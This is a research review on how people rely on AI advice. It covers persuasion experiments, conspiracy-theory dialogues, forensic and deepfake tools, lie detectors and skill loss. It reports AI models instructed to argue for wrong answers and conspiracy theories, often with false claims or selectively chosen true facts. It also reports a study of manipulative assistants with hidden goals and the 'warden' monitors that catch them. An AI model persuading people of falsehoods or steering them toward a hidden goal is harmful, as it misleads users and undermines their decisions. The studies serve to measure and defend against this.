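Claude was more persuasive than the paid humans, whether it argued for right or wrong answers. It raised accuracy by 12.2 points when it was right and lowered it by 15.1 points when it was wrong. If people responded the same way at other error rates, Claude's help would improve their scores as long as it was right more than about 55% of the time. In a follow-up with DeepSeek v3, arguments for right answers raised accuracy by 8.3 points and arguments for wrong answers lowered it by 17.5.

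Claude wrote about 70 words per conversation, and the human persuaders wrote about 14. Claude also used more words of total certainty, such as "completely" and "totally", and persuaders who used more of these words tended to succeed more often. The researchers only counted these words, so some other feature of Claude's writing may explain the link.

On the first question of the quiz, people followed Claude about 13 percentage points more often than they followed human persuaders, and this lead shrank by about a point with each question. The decline was significant only when Claude argued for wrong answers. Liu and colleagues also found that after people had stayed at least 80% sure of a right answer while Claude argued against it, they followed its advice 60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%. They did not become warier of human persuaders in the same way. The people who saw through Claude's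 argument may have been harder to persuade in general.

### Learning how far to trust an adviser

Jones and colleagues ran four preregistered experiments on how people adjust to an adviser's record. They wrote 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, chosen because people often get them wrong. One question was whether the water level in a swimming pool rises or falls when someone takes a rock out of a floating canoe and drops it in the pool (the level falls). In the first two experiments, participants got 49% of the questions right, about what they would have scored by guessing.

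Each participant answered all 30 questions and said how sure they were of each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered those again. The researchers warned them in the instructions that the adviser might not always be correct. In the first four conversations, the adviser built a track record by arguing for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers recorded how often people switched to its answer. The researchers told only some participants the correct answer after each conversation.

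The adviser in the first three experiments was GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model. The table shows how often it won people over in the fifth conversation:

| Participant's view of the fifth question | Feedback | Adviser had always been right | Right half the time | Never right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure (first experiment) | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Unsure (second experiment) | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
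| Confident and correct (third experiment) | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| Confident and correct (third experiment) | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |

With feedback, people trusted the adviser with the better record more. Without feedback, an adviser's record made no significant difference to how persuasive it was, even when one adviser had been wrong all four times and the other had been right all four times. The gap between 38% and 48% in the last row is not significant.

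In the third experiment, the final advice was always wrong. After the adviser had given four correct answers, each confirmed as correct, 67% of people gave up a correct answer that they had been about 95% sure of. Their trust was reasonable, but it made them easy to mislead when the adviser changed its behaviour without warning.

People without feedback resisted many of the wrong arguments. During the first four conversations of the third experiment, they accepted the adviser's answer in 81% of disagreements when it was right and 48% when it was wrong. But they didn't seem to conclude that the adviser was unreliable. In the second experiment, people said that the adviser with the perfect record had made fewer mistakes than the others, but then relied on all three about equally. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, by contrast, people became warier of Claude as the quiz went on. Liu's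 participants had money at stake and Jones's did not, which may be part of the reason.

People's trust in the adviser started high and fell as they got feedback about its mistakes. Jones and colleagues had expected people to start out cautious and to trust a good adviser more over time. Even people who knew the adviser was often wrong could not tell whether it was making honest errors or following instructions to mislead them.

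#### Bare hints and human advisers

To find out how much the conversation mattered, the researchers gave some participants in the third experiment a one-line hint that named an answer and gave no reasons. Conversations changed people's minds 42% of the time and hints 17%, and conversation made the adviser more persuasive whatever its record. The record mattered for hints too. With feedback, people followed hints 25% of the time when the source had a perfect record and 6% of the time when it was always wrong. They may have treated the record simply as a sign of whether the next answer would be right.

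The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisers, and everyone got feedback. Across all five conversations, people ended up agreeing with the AI 83% of the time and with the humans 65% of the time. A good record also made more difference for the AI. In the final conversation, the AI changed people's minds 90% of the time if it had always been right and 55% of the time if it had been right half the time. For human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%, a difference that could be due to chance.

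Human advisers may have gained less because they explained themselves badly. Even when arguing for the right answer, they made false statements in 35% of their conversations, compared with about 5% for the AI. One adviser correctly said that a helium balloon moves forward in an accelerating car, but wrongly explained that the helium makes it "defy gravity".

Jones's participants changed their minds far more often than people in most persuasion experiments. The adviser always disagreed with them in the final conversation, so they could all move toward its view, and most people care less about canoes than about politics. Most participants were students at one American university, and all five conversations took place in one sitting.

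### Conversations about conspiracy theories

The best-known evidence that talking to an AI can correct false beliefs comes from a 2024 paper by Costello, Pennycook and Rand, *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed, on topics ranging from faked moon landings to plots involving vaccines, and then discussed it with GPT-4, which argued against it. Belief in the theories fell, and the reduction lasted.

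The method also works on new theories, where an AI has less published material to draw on. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) tested it on theories about the first attempt to assassinate Donald Trump and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk. On a scale from 0 to 100, belief was about 7 points lower than among people who had chatted with the AI about something unrelated, and about 6 points lower than among people who had read a fixed list of information. The second comparison suggests that the conversation itself helped.

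Neither paper had the AI argue for the theories. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested this in four experiments with 3,996 Americans, reported in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and was randomly assigned to an AI that argued for it or against it. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories as false. In the first experiment, average belief started at 55 out of 100, so it had about as much room to rise as to fall.

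The first three experiments used versions of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and the fourth used models that were current in early 2026:

| Model | Change in belief when it argued for the theory | Change when it argued against | False claims when arguing for |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o, standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
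| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |

The instructions allowed the AI to lie in every row except the third. GPT-4o strengthened belief about as much as it weakened it. Its ordinary safeguards made almost no difference, because the standard version agreed to promote the theories as readily as the version without safeguards. The fourth experiment also included GPT-5.2, which promoted the theory in only 21% of the conversations where it had instructions to do so, and argued against it in most of the others. Belief among those participants fell by 14 points.

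Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments reduced its ability to promote conspiracy theories by about two-thirds and barely affected its ability to debunk them. Part of the drop came from conversations in which the model did not argue for the theory and, as it presented accurate facts, often ended up arguing against it. A propagandist would leave the instruction out, so it works as a safeguard only if developers build it into the model.

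Most of what GPT-4o said in favour of the theories was true, even when it was allowed to lie. It misled people by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out their context. In each of the first two experiments, belief still rose by about 11 points in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims. Among the newer models, Claude told far fewer falsehoods than Gemini or Grok and raised belief at least as much. A fact-checker that examines claims one at a time could therefore miss the problem, since each claim may be true while the conclusion is false.

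The effects were easy to reverse. At the end of the first experiment, people who had heard the case for a theory were told that the AI had misled them, then had a second conversation that corrected its false claims. Their belief in the theory fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. But this correction came within minutes and covered everything the AI had got wrong, whereas someone who picks up a false belief from a chatbot at home may never receive a correction.

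In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation and said how likely they were to share it. After the AI had argued against the theory, the share of people willing to post in its favour fell by 24 points. After Claude or Grok had argued for it, that share rose by only about 9 points, and neither rise was statistically significant. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more cautious in public, where their reputation is at stake. They measured only what people said they would do, because having participants spread conspiracy theories would have been unethical.

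### Whether the truth is easier to argue for

Some people hope that the truth has a built-in advantage in argument, because someone defending a false claim may have to contradict themselves, and a listener may notice that something doesn't fit. If so, people could use discussion to tell true claims from false ones, even with an adviser they had no reason to trust.

Costello's experiments are a fairly clean test because participants started near the middle of the scale. When GPT-4o was free to lie, it was on average no more persuasive when it argued against a false theory than when it argued for one. But large shifts were more common when it argued against one. In the first experiment, 16% of people moved at least 40 points when the AI argued against a theory, compared with 7% when it argued in favour.

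The quiz results of Liu and colleagues can support either view, depending on how the effect is measured. Claude's arguments for wrong answers lowered accuracy by more percentage points than its arguments for right answers raised it. But people working alone were already right 70% of the time, so arguments for right answers could raise accuracy by at most 30 points. Claude corrected about 41% of the answers that people would have got wrong and turned about 22% of those they would have got right into wrong ones, which looks like a clear advantage for the truth.

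Guessing could explain this pattern. Suppose people knew the answers to 40% of the questions and guessed on the other 60%, getting half of those right. They would still be right 70% of the time. Claude could then raise accuracy by up to 30 points by correcting wrong guesses, or lower it by up to 30 points by overturning lucky ones. It raised accuracy by 12 points when it corrected people and lowered it by 15 when it misled them. On these assumptions, true claims had no advantage where people were guessing, and the overall pattern would arise because people held on to what they knew.

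Jones and colleagues measured confidence directly, and their data fit this explanation. They pooled 677 disagreements between a participant and an AI whose track record gave no clue to whether it was right. Participants sided with the AI 81% of the time when it argued for the truth and 71% when it argued for a falsehood. According to their statistical model, the gap was about 1 percentage point for people who were 50% sure of their answer and about 17 points for those who were 90% sure. Almost all of the gap came from people who were confident in a correct answer and refused to give it up.

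The advantage of arguing for the truth also depended on conversation. In the third experiment, bare hints without feedback were no more persuasive when they were true. The advantage was larger for human advisers than for GPT-5. Human advisers won 65% of final disagreements when they argued for the truth and 33% when they argued for a falsehood. In the same experiment, GPT-5 won 78% and 63%, a gap that fell just short of statistical significance. If better persuaders depend less on being right, the advantage may shrink as AI systems improve.

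The AI had difficulty defending falsehoods partly because it sometimes gave up its assigned position. GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 did so in 8% of the conversations in which they had to defend a false answer, but in only one of the 1,467 in which they had to defend a true one. Nearly half of these cases involved a single puzzle about a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day. When Jones and colleagues excluded conversations in which the AI gave up, the overall advantage for true answers fell just short of statistical significance, but it still grew with people's confidence.

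It is also hard to tell whether an AI argues better for a right answer because the answer is true or because the AI would have given it anyway. The human advisers offer some evidence against the second explanation, since they argued for right answers about as successfully when they had first got the question wrong (57%) as when they had got it right (55%).

So the truth seems easier to argue for, but mainly to people who already know it. This advantage is little help to someone who asks an AI because they don't know the answer. Even confidence was a poor guide on Jones's questions. People were at least 90% sure of only 21% of their answers, and 45% of those answers were wrong.

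### A second AI that warns the user

Another AI might be able to spot a misleading adviser when people can't. *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 120 people. Each participant talked to an AI in four situations: choosing between two job candidates, giving a coding assistant access to files, picking a business strategy and investing in one of three funds. The AI had a hidden goal in two of these, such as selling a fund with a high fee, and was honest in the other two.

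The experiment also tested a "warden", a second AI that read the conversation as it happened and could send the user private warnings. It could not block anything, and the user could ignore it. The adviser ran on Google's Gemini 3 Flash and the warden on Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older and weaker model.

The decision matched the manipulative AI's goal 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% of the time with one. The drop was 38 to 45 percentage points in three of the situations, but in the hiring task it was 19 points and not statistically significant.

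The warden also raised false alarms. When the adviser was honest, people with a warden made the appropriate decision 8.6 points less often. In the hiring task, the warden often flagged ordinary discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses as an attempt to steer the user.

Whether a warden does more good than harm depends on how common manipulation is. If bad decisions are equally harmful with honest and manipulative assistants, a warden with these results helps overall only when more than about 20% of conversations are manipulative. For most people, the share is probably well below that. But the mistakes may not be equally harmful. In the file-access task, people who were too cautious with an honest assistant usually offered it a few specific files instead of a whole folder, which is a small loss compared with giving an attacker access to one's home directory.

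Wachowiak and colleagues also ran about 16,000 simulated conversations in which an AI played the user. Wardens cut the manipulator's success rate from 34.7% to 12.3%, and even wardens much weaker than the manipulator gave substantial protection. The protection from weaker wardens matters for assisted oversight, where the system doing the checking may be less capable than the one it checks. But the manipulators were told to manipulate, and a system that learned to mislead during training might leave fewer signs for a warden to find.

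The experiment tested decisions, not beliefs about facts. A warden can detect that a broker keeps returning to one fund without identifying which fund is best. To warn someone about a false claim in an otherwise ordinary answer, the warden would often need to identify the claim as false, which is the same problem any other AI fact-checker faces. Participants rated the warden's trustworthiness 3.9 out of 5 on average, so many might also follow it when it was wrong.

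## Studies of forensic matching, deepfakes and lie detection

Some systems that help people judge evidence give no argument for their answers. A fingerprint search returns a ranked list of possible matches, a face-recognition program may add a similarity score, and a deepfake detector labels an image "real" or "fake". A person then makes the final decision and may accuse someone innocent. Overall accuracy gives equal weight to false accusations and missed culprits, so it helps to count them separately.

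### Fingerprint searches

When police find a fingerprint at a crime scene, an examiner can enter it into an Automated Fingerprint Identification System (AFIS). The system compares the print with those in a large database and returns a list of candidates ranked by similarity score. The examiner then compares each candidate with the crime-scene print by eye and judges it a match, a non-match or inconclusive.

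A large database may contain a stranger's fingerprint that closely resembles the one from the scene. After a terrorist attack in Madrid in March 2004, an FBI search returned 20 candidates, including Brandon Mayfield, an American lawyer. Hefetz (2025), in *Evaluating bias in forensic evidence*, recounts that three FBI experts and an examiner appointed by the court for the defence all confirmed the match. The FBI arrested Mayfield, but he was released two weeks later, after Spanish police traced the print to another man. None of the experts had made a fully independent, blind comparison, so their agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed.

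Dror, Wertheim and colleagues (2012), in *Impact of Human-Technology Cooperation and Distributed Cognition in Forensic Science*, tested whether the order of the candidate list affects professionals. They gave 23 fingerprint examiners 3,680 lists as part of their normal casework, with an average of 15 candidates per list. Some lists included the true match, which the researchers placed at or near the top or bottom.

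The true match's position in the list affected how often examiners missed it, either by ruling it out or by calling the comparison inconclusive. When examiners chose a wrong print, it was more likely to be near the top of the list, and they sometimes chose one even when the right print was further down. *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability* (Dror and Wertheim, 2011), a report on the same research, adds that position mattered most when examiners spent little time on a comparison. The similarity scores of the matching prints had no effect.

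This is good evidence that order influences professionals, because the examiners were doing their usual work and the researchers controlled where the match appeared. It does not show that examiners would make fewer mistakes without a ranking. In a real search, most true matches appear at the top, so looking hardest there usually helps. It led to errors in this study because the researchers had moved the matches.

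### Scores and criminal records in face recognition

Police also search databases of faces, usually with an image from a security camera. Some programs show a confidence score for each possible match and whatever the police know about the person. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (Stewart and Kukucka, 2025) tested both kinds of information on 149 lay people in the United States.

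In each of two tasks, participants compared a suspect's face with the faces of three other men, rated how similar each one looked and said which of them, if any, had committed the crime. The right answer was always "none of them", because the researchers had picked lookalikes who were presumably innocent. In one task, the three men's faces had confidence scores of 98, 90 and 84. In the other, participants read that one man had committed similar crimes before, one had been in prison when the crime took place and one had served in the US Coast Guard. The researchers assigned the scores and biographical details at random.

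| What participants read about the man | Similarity rating (1 to 7) | Share of identifications |
|---|---|---|
| Score of 98 | 4.21 | 34.5% |
| Score of 90 | 3.58 | 31.8% |
| Score of 84 | 3.20 | 33.6% |
| Similar crimes in the past | 3.53 | 51.2% |
| In prison at the time | 3.22 | 26.2% |
| Served in the Coast Guard | 3.14 | 22.6% |

(The last column covers only people who identified someone: 110 in the task with scores and 84 in the other.)

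People thought a face looked more like the suspect's when it had a high score, but they were not more likely to identify that man as the suspect. A criminal record had a smaller effect on how similar a face looked, but about half of those who identified someone chose the man with the record.

Stewart and Kukucka suggest two reasons for the difference. A story about someone may influence people more than a number does. The task with scores may also have been easier, because it used white faces while the other used Black faces, and most participants were white. People find it harder to recognise faces of another race, and bias tends to be stronger when a judgment is hard.

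A third possible explanation is that a score reflects only the man's face, which participants could see for themselves, whereas a criminal record is a reason to suspect him whatever he looks like. All three scores were also high, so participants may have taken them to mean that any of the men was a plausible match. The experiment could also have missed a moderate effect, because with only 110 identifications, the true share for the man with the top score could be anywhere from about 26% to 43%.

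Even the effect on similarity ratings is hard to interpret, because the man with a score of 98 always appeared first. Some of his advantage may have come from his position, which is what influenced the fingerprint examiners. Many participants also paid little attention. When the researchers asked which of six statements about the men were true, only 21 of the 149 made fewer than two mistakes. Some may have noticed that a man had been in prison but missed that this gave him an alibi.

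Professionals might do better, but training does not seem to make people immune. Stewart and Kukucka cite research in which professional face examiners made errors about 30% of the time in simulated searches. They also cite an experiment in which fingerprint examiners changed 17% of their own earlier judgments after hearing that the suspect had confessed or had an alibi. Many people who run face searches also have no training. According to a US government report cited by Stewart and Kukucka, only 5% of the FBI agents who used the technology had completed a formal course.

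### Hiding scores and shuffling lists

To prevent these biases, Stewart and Kukucka recommend that face-recognition programs leave out criminal records, hide the scores and show the candidates in random order. A less strict option is to reveal the scores only after the examiner has recorded a decision, and to record any change the examiner then makes. They also recommend that a second examiner check the result without knowing the first one's answer. Police could also add faces of people who can't be guilty, such as those who died before the crime, so that some mistakes would be obvious.

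Stewart and Kukucka did not test any of these safeguards, which could have drawbacks. An examiner who never sees a good program's score loses evidence and may miss a true match. Shuffling moves many true matches away from the top of the list. Examiners who know the order is random have less reason to skim the rest of the list, but they would have to study every face with equal care, and some searches return hundreds.

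The main argument for hiding scores from examiners is that it keeps their judgment independent. A jury told that a program found a match and an expert confirmed it will probably treat these as two pieces of evidence. If the score swayed the expert, the jury is partly counting the same evidence twice, even if the expert is right. Examiners can avoid most of this problem and still use the score if they record a decision before seeing it.

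Shuffling fingerprint candidates is likely to be a better safeguard than hiding their scores, since examiners responded to position and not to scores. In face searches, the case is strongest for removing criminal records, which had the largest effect on whom people identified.

### Deepfake detectors

Deepfakes are images, videos or recordings made or altered with AI. Detectors can help people spot them, but a detector that flags a genuine photograph as fake may discredit real evidence or the person who supplied it.

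*Understanding the Role of Visual Explanations in Human-AI Collaborations* (2026) reports an online study in which 381 lay people, a representative sample of UK residents, judged images of faces with AI advice. Visual explanations made them more accurate and increased their trust in the AI, but did not help them tell good advice from bad. People who saw explanations still often followed wrong advice and rejected correct advice.

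Accuracy can rise simply because people follow the AI more often. Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time and people follow its advice 60% of the time, whether it is right or wrong. They will be right on 56% of images. If an explanation raises the rate at which they follow the AI to 70%, they will be right on 62%, even though they are no better at noticing its mistakes. If the AI were usually wrong, following it more often would lower their accuracy.

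#### Public tools in the hands of professionals

*How Effective Are Publicly Accessible Deepfake Detection Tools?* (Rettinger, Beaumont and colleagues, 2026) tested six free tools. Two professional investigators with law enforcement experience ran the tests. Three tools were classifiers, which label an image real or fake and give a confidence score. The other three were forensic tools, which highlight features such as uneven compression for the user to interpret, so their results depend partly on the investigator.

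| Tool | Type | Fakes caught | Genuine images called fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forensically | Forensic | 83% | 30% |
| FotoForensics | Forensic | 84% | 43% |
| InVID & WeVerify | Forensic | 87% | 62% |
| FaceOnLive | Classifier | 70% | 8% |
| Bitmind | Classifier | 52% | 8% |
| DecopyAI | Classifier | 48% | 7% |
| Investigator without tools | | 94% | 7% |

The investigators caught most fakes with the forensic tools but also called many genuine images fake. Saving a photograph again or resizing it can leave traces that look like tampering. In one genuine photograph, a brightly coloured object against a contrasting background set off several of InVID & WeVerify's checks. The classifiers labelled fewer genuine images as fake but missed many fakes. All three missed all ten images made with HeyGen, a commercial program for creating avatars.

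A single investigator working without tools was right 94% of the time, more often than any of the six tools. The investigator judged the same 150 images as the classifiers, but the forensic tools were tested on 100 different images. Because the investigator judged the images before seeing any classifier's answers, the comparison can't show whether those answers would have helped.

A classifier might still help an investigator choose which images to check again. The investigator made about nine mistakes and disagreed with FaceOnLive, the most accurate classifier, on about 35 images. FaceOnLive was right on about six of those. By rechecking the 35 images, the investigator could have corrected up to two-thirds of the mistakes, but only if the investigator could tell which six answers to change.

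#### People and detectors make different mistakes

The largest comparison, *Human–AI Ensembles Improve Deepfake Detection in Low-to-Medium Quality Videos* (Postiglione, Gortner and Subrahmanian, 2026), tested 200 lay people and 95 AI detectors on two sets of videos. One set came from YouTube and mostly showed clear, front-facing people. The other set were phone recordings of people doing everyday things at home, with the face swapped in half of the recordings. Each participant rated 60 videos from one set.

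On average, people were right on 74% of the YouTube videos, compared with 61% for the detectors. On the home videos, people were right 78% of the time and the detectors 54%, barely better than guessing. Many of the detectors were weak, but some did far better than others on the YouTube videos, so someone who picked a good one would get more help than the average suggests.

Postiglione and colleagues also averaged the ratings within each group and then gave the two groups equal weight in a combined verdict:

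| Videos | People's ratings averaged | Detectors' ratings averaged | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube | 89.0% | 86.9% | 94.1% |
| Home recordings | 92.8% | 60.7% | 92.4% |

Combining human and detector judgments improved accuracy on the YouTube videos but not on the home recordings, where the detectors did badly. It eliminated confident mistakes in both sets, because people and detectors were never confidently wrong about the same video. Most of the confident mistakes in the averaged human ratings were deepfakes judged to be real, while all eight of the detectors' were real videos judged to be fake.

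Eight mistakes are too few to show that detectors generally err in that direction. The classifiers in the experiment by Rettinger and colleagues erred in the other direction, missing many fakes but rarely flagging genuine images. The direction probably depends on a detector's training and the images it judges, so users can't assume that a detector will make up for human weaknesses.

No participant saw a detector's verdict, so the combined figures come from independent judgments. People who had seen a verdict might have repeated some of the detector's mistakes.

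The detectors' confidence scores were a weak guide to when to trust them. On the YouTube videos, the detectors' average confidence was 85% when they were right and 81% when they were wrong. The gap was larger for people, who averaged 87% when right and 74% when wrong. Rettinger and colleagues likewise found that classifiers could label fakes as real with high confidence.

### Lie detectors and accusations

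People are poor at spotting lies and usually assume that others are telling the truth. *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior* (von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues, 2024) examines how an AI lie detector might change this. The researchers asked 986 people to each write one true and one false statement about their weekend plans. The writers could earn £2 if a reader believed their lie. The researchers then trained a classifier on the statements. It was right 67% of the time, catching 81% of lies but also labelling 47% of true statements as lies.

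Another 2,040 lay people each read one statement and decided whether it was true. They earned 50p for a correct answer and knew that half of the statements were lies. They also knew that an accusation could cost the writer money. The researchers randomly assigned them to four groups of 510. One group had no classifier, and another always saw its verdict. A third could buy the verdict for 5p. The last group could ask to buy it, but those who did learned that it was unavailable.

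| | Accuracy | Correct accusations | False accusations |
|---|---|---|---|
| No classifier | 46% | 40 | 58 |
| Verdict always shown | 56% | 94 | 61 |
| Verdict for sale | 51% | 83 | 79 |
| Verdict unavailable | 48% | 55 | 63 |
| The classifier's own verdicts | 67% | 206 | 120 |

(The counts are per 510 statements and follow from the published percentages.)

Without the classifier, people accused only 19% of writers of lying, and their accuracy was no better than chance. The accusation rate rose to 30% when they always saw the verdict and 32% when they could buy it. Von Schenk and colleagues warn that such tools could damage trust between people. But when everyone saw the verdict, nearly all the additional accusations were correct, and false accusations rose only from 58 to 61. There were 79 false accusations when people could buy the verdict, but the difference between 61 and 79 could be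 due to chance.

People would have been more accurate if they had copied the classifier every time, but they would also have made about twice as many false accusations. By the usual definition, people who rejected its correct "lie" verdicts relied on it too little. Their reluctance to accuse anyone also protected many truthful writers. Whether they were right to be reluctant depends on how much worse it is to accuse an honest person than to believe a liar.

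The balance also depends on how common lies are. If only 10% of statements were lies, this classifier would flag about 81 lies and 424 true statements in every 1,000, so 84% of the statements it flagged would be true.

About 31% of people paid for the algorithm's verdict when they could. They agreed with 85% of its "lie" verdicts, whereas people who saw the verdict without asking agreed with 40%. Von Schenk and colleagues suggest that people who ask for a verdict may feel they can shift responsibility for an accusation onto the algorithm.

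The gap could also arise because some people are more willing to use such a tool, in which case asking for the verdict may have had no effect of its own. Suppose that 31% of the people who always saw the verdict would have bought it and followed 85% of its "lie" verdicts, while the rest ignored it and accused 20% of writers, the same share as the people who did not buy it. The group as a whole would then have agreed with about 40% of "lie" verdicts, as it did.

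### Resistance to "lie" verdicts

An experiment with a similar classifier seems to point the other way. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (Loconte, Monaro and colleagues, 2025) found that people resisted an AI's accusations, especially confident ones. The analysis covered 373 lay people, who each read ten statements about events such as an operation, a car accident or a missed deadline. Each statement came with a verdict from an invented AI on a scale from −50 (certainly a lie) to +50 (certainly true), and participants answered on the same scale. The AI was 89% accurate for some participants and 54% accurate for the rest.

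Participants' ratings were on average 19 points closer to "true" than the AI's when it called a statement a lie, and 5 points closer to "lie" when it called a statement true. They deviated less from the more accurate AI, but their ratings were still 17 points closer to "true" than its ratings when it called a statement a lie. People who thought that they, or people in general, were better than the AI at spotting lies tended to deviate more.

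Loconte and colleagues measured performance by the chance that a random true statement would get a more truthful rating than a random lie. A perfect judge would score 1, and someone guessing would score 0.5. The better AI scored 0.90 by itself, but people who used it scored 0.76. People who used the weaker AI scored 0.57, and that AI scored 0.54 by itself, a difference that was not significant. These scores are not percentages of correct answers, although the paper's discussion and a news report, *Humans actively undermine AI lie detectors* (Setionago, 2026), describe them as accuracy.

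The experiment had no group without AI advice, so it can't show how much the advice helped. It probably helped, since people with the better AI did much better than those with the weaker one. But people with the better AI would have done even better if they had always followed its advice. Loconte and colleagues also describe an earlier study in which a classifier was 69% accurate on its own, but accuracy fell to the level of chance when people could adjust or overrule its verdicts.

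The finding about confidence is weaker than the paper's title suggests, because it results partly from how the study measured responses to the AI. Suppose the AI rates a statement −45 and a participant rates it −20. Both think it is a lie, but the participant is counted as moving 25 points towards "true". If the AI had rated it −5, the same answer would be counted as moving 15 points towards "lie". Even someone who ignored the AI would therefore appear to resist its most confident accusations most strongly. The measurement method does not explain why people moved further from "lie" verdicts than from "true" ones, so their reluctance to accuse is probably real.

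#### Why the results seem to conflict

The two lie-detection experiments differ mainly in what the researchers compared people with. Von Schenk and colleagues found that people with the classifier made more accusations than people without it, while Loconte and colleagues found that people made fewer accusations than the AI. Both patterns occurred in von Schenk's experiment, where people who always saw the classifier's verdict rejected 60% of its accusations and only 13% of its "true" verdicts, but still accused more writers than people without the classifier did.

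Several other differences could have made Loconte's participants more resistant:

- **Choice.** They saw every verdict whether they wanted it or not. In von Schenk's experiment, only the people who had paid for a verdict followed most accusations.
- **Rewards.** They earned nothing extra for being right, so they had less reason to make an uncomfortable accusation. But their accusations also had no consequences for the writers, which might have made them freer to accuse.
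- **The accusation itself.** Doubting someone's weekend plans is less serious than suggesting that they lied to get money from an insurer.
- **The scale.** Von Schenk's participants had to choose between "true" and "false", while Loconte's could partly agree by moving the slider less far.

Loconte's participants also knew how accurate their AI was, while von Schenk's had to guess. Loconte and colleagues suggest that knowing the accuracy can discourage people from blindly following accusations. They did not test a group without this information, so they can't tell whether it had that effect. Knowing that the AI was 89% accurate should have given the people who used it a reason to follow its advice more.

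### Equal accuracy with different errors

A lie detector can change how often people accuse others as well as how accurate they are. Response bias, a general lean towards one answer, can also change without any visible effect on accuracy. Consider two examiners who each assess 500 guilty and 500 innocent suspects and are equally good at telling them apart (both have a d′ of 1). One needs slightly more evidence than the other before declaring a match:

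| | More evidence needed (c = 0.17) | Less evidence needed (c = −0.17) |
|---|---|---|
| Guilty suspects missed | 186 | 126 |
| Innocent suspects accused | 126 | 186 |
| Accuracy | 69% | 69% |

These figures are invented, but the gap between the examiners matches the largest shift that Benk and Miller found in their word-puzzle experiment with lay people. They designed the puzzle to resemble a forensic decision, in which someone must judge whether the evidence supports a match. Some groups saw AI recommendations, while another used an AI that made no recommendation but let participants explore the evidence for and against a theme.

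Accuracy was about the same with either kind of help, but people's criterion differed. Compared with no AI, it was 0.19 lower with a bare recommendation and 0.34 lower with a recommendation and an explanation. With AI help that included no recommendation, it was 0.09 lower, which could be due to chance. In two of the groups that saw recommendations, the criterion also fell between the practice round and the test.

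A lower criterion isn't necessarily worse, because people working without AI were very reluctant to say that a theme was present, and the recommendations moved them towards the middle. In a search for missing children, an examiner might reasonably accept more false matches to avoid overlooking a real one, but in a criminal trial the same shift would put more innocent people at risk. People working without a recommendation also took longer, spending 48.5 seconds per puzzle compared with 28.9 for those who saw a bare recommendation.

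## Studies of repeated use and loss of skill

Someone who checks every rumour with a chatbot might slowly get better or worse at judging claims without it. Only a few studies of fact-checking have tested people on new claims after taking the AI away. There is more evidence from mathematics, reading and medicine, though not all of it applies to judging claims.

### Not learning, losing skill and easing off

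People can do worse without an AI for different reasons. They may have failed to learn, because the AI did the work that would have given them practice. They may have lost a skill through disuse. Or they may be tired, or try less hard, in the minutes after the AI disappears, and recover by the next day. These invented scores show how the three would look in people who all start at 65% unaided accuracy:

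| | Before | Just after the session | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practised without AI | 65% | 70% | 70% |
| Used AI and failed to learn | 65% | 65% | 65% |
| Used AI and lost skill | 65% | 60% | 60% |
| Used AI and eased off afterwards | 65% | 60% | 70% |

If a study tests people only immediately after the session, researchers cannot distinguish lost skill from reduced effort. Without a comparison group that practises without AI, they also cannot show that AI users missed out on an improvement, and they might attribute a drop in performance to the AI when it came from boredom or a harder set of claims.

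A good study would therefore randomly assign people to practise with or without AI, test everyone beforehand, and retest them immediately and after a break. It would rotate the claims between sessions so each test was equally hard. Paying for correct answers in some of the tests would help show whether people could still do the task when they tried. *Verification Learning Theory* (2026), a theoretical paper, sets a stricter standard, in which people judge new claims on unfamiliar topics months after they last practised. The longest gap in the fact-checking studies described below is two weeks.

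### A month of checking news with a chatbot

For *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills* (2026), Rani, Danry and colleagues recruited 105 adults in the United States and Britain for three sessions over four weeks. Of these, 28 dropped out and 10 failed attention checks, leaving 67.

In each session, people first judged whether four news items, each a headline with an image, were real or AI-generated. Half of the items were fake. People then discussed the same items with a chatbot and judged them again. The chatbot ran on GPT-4o, could search the web and tried to persuade people of the right answer. Finally, people judged four new items alone.

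| Comparison | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| With the chatbot, compared with before it in the same session | +21.3 points on average |
| New items just after using it, week 4 compared with week 0 | −15.3 points |
| Items at the start of the session, week 4 compared with week 0 | −6.8 points, not significant |

Almost all of the 15.3-point drop came from fake items. Accuracy on those fell by about 13 points from each session to the next, while accuracy on real items barely changed. If people had only become more inclined to answer "real", their accuracy on real items should have risen. It did not, so they probably also became worse at telling real items from fake ones.

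The scores at the start of each session are the better test of lasting skill, because two weeks had passed since people last used the chatbot. The 95% confidence interval for the change ran from a loss of 15.3 points to a gain of 1.7, and the score was slightly higher in week 2 than in week 0. So the study neither establishes nor rules out a lasting loss. It also gives no sign of learning, but people had discussed only eight items with the chatbot by the start of the last session.

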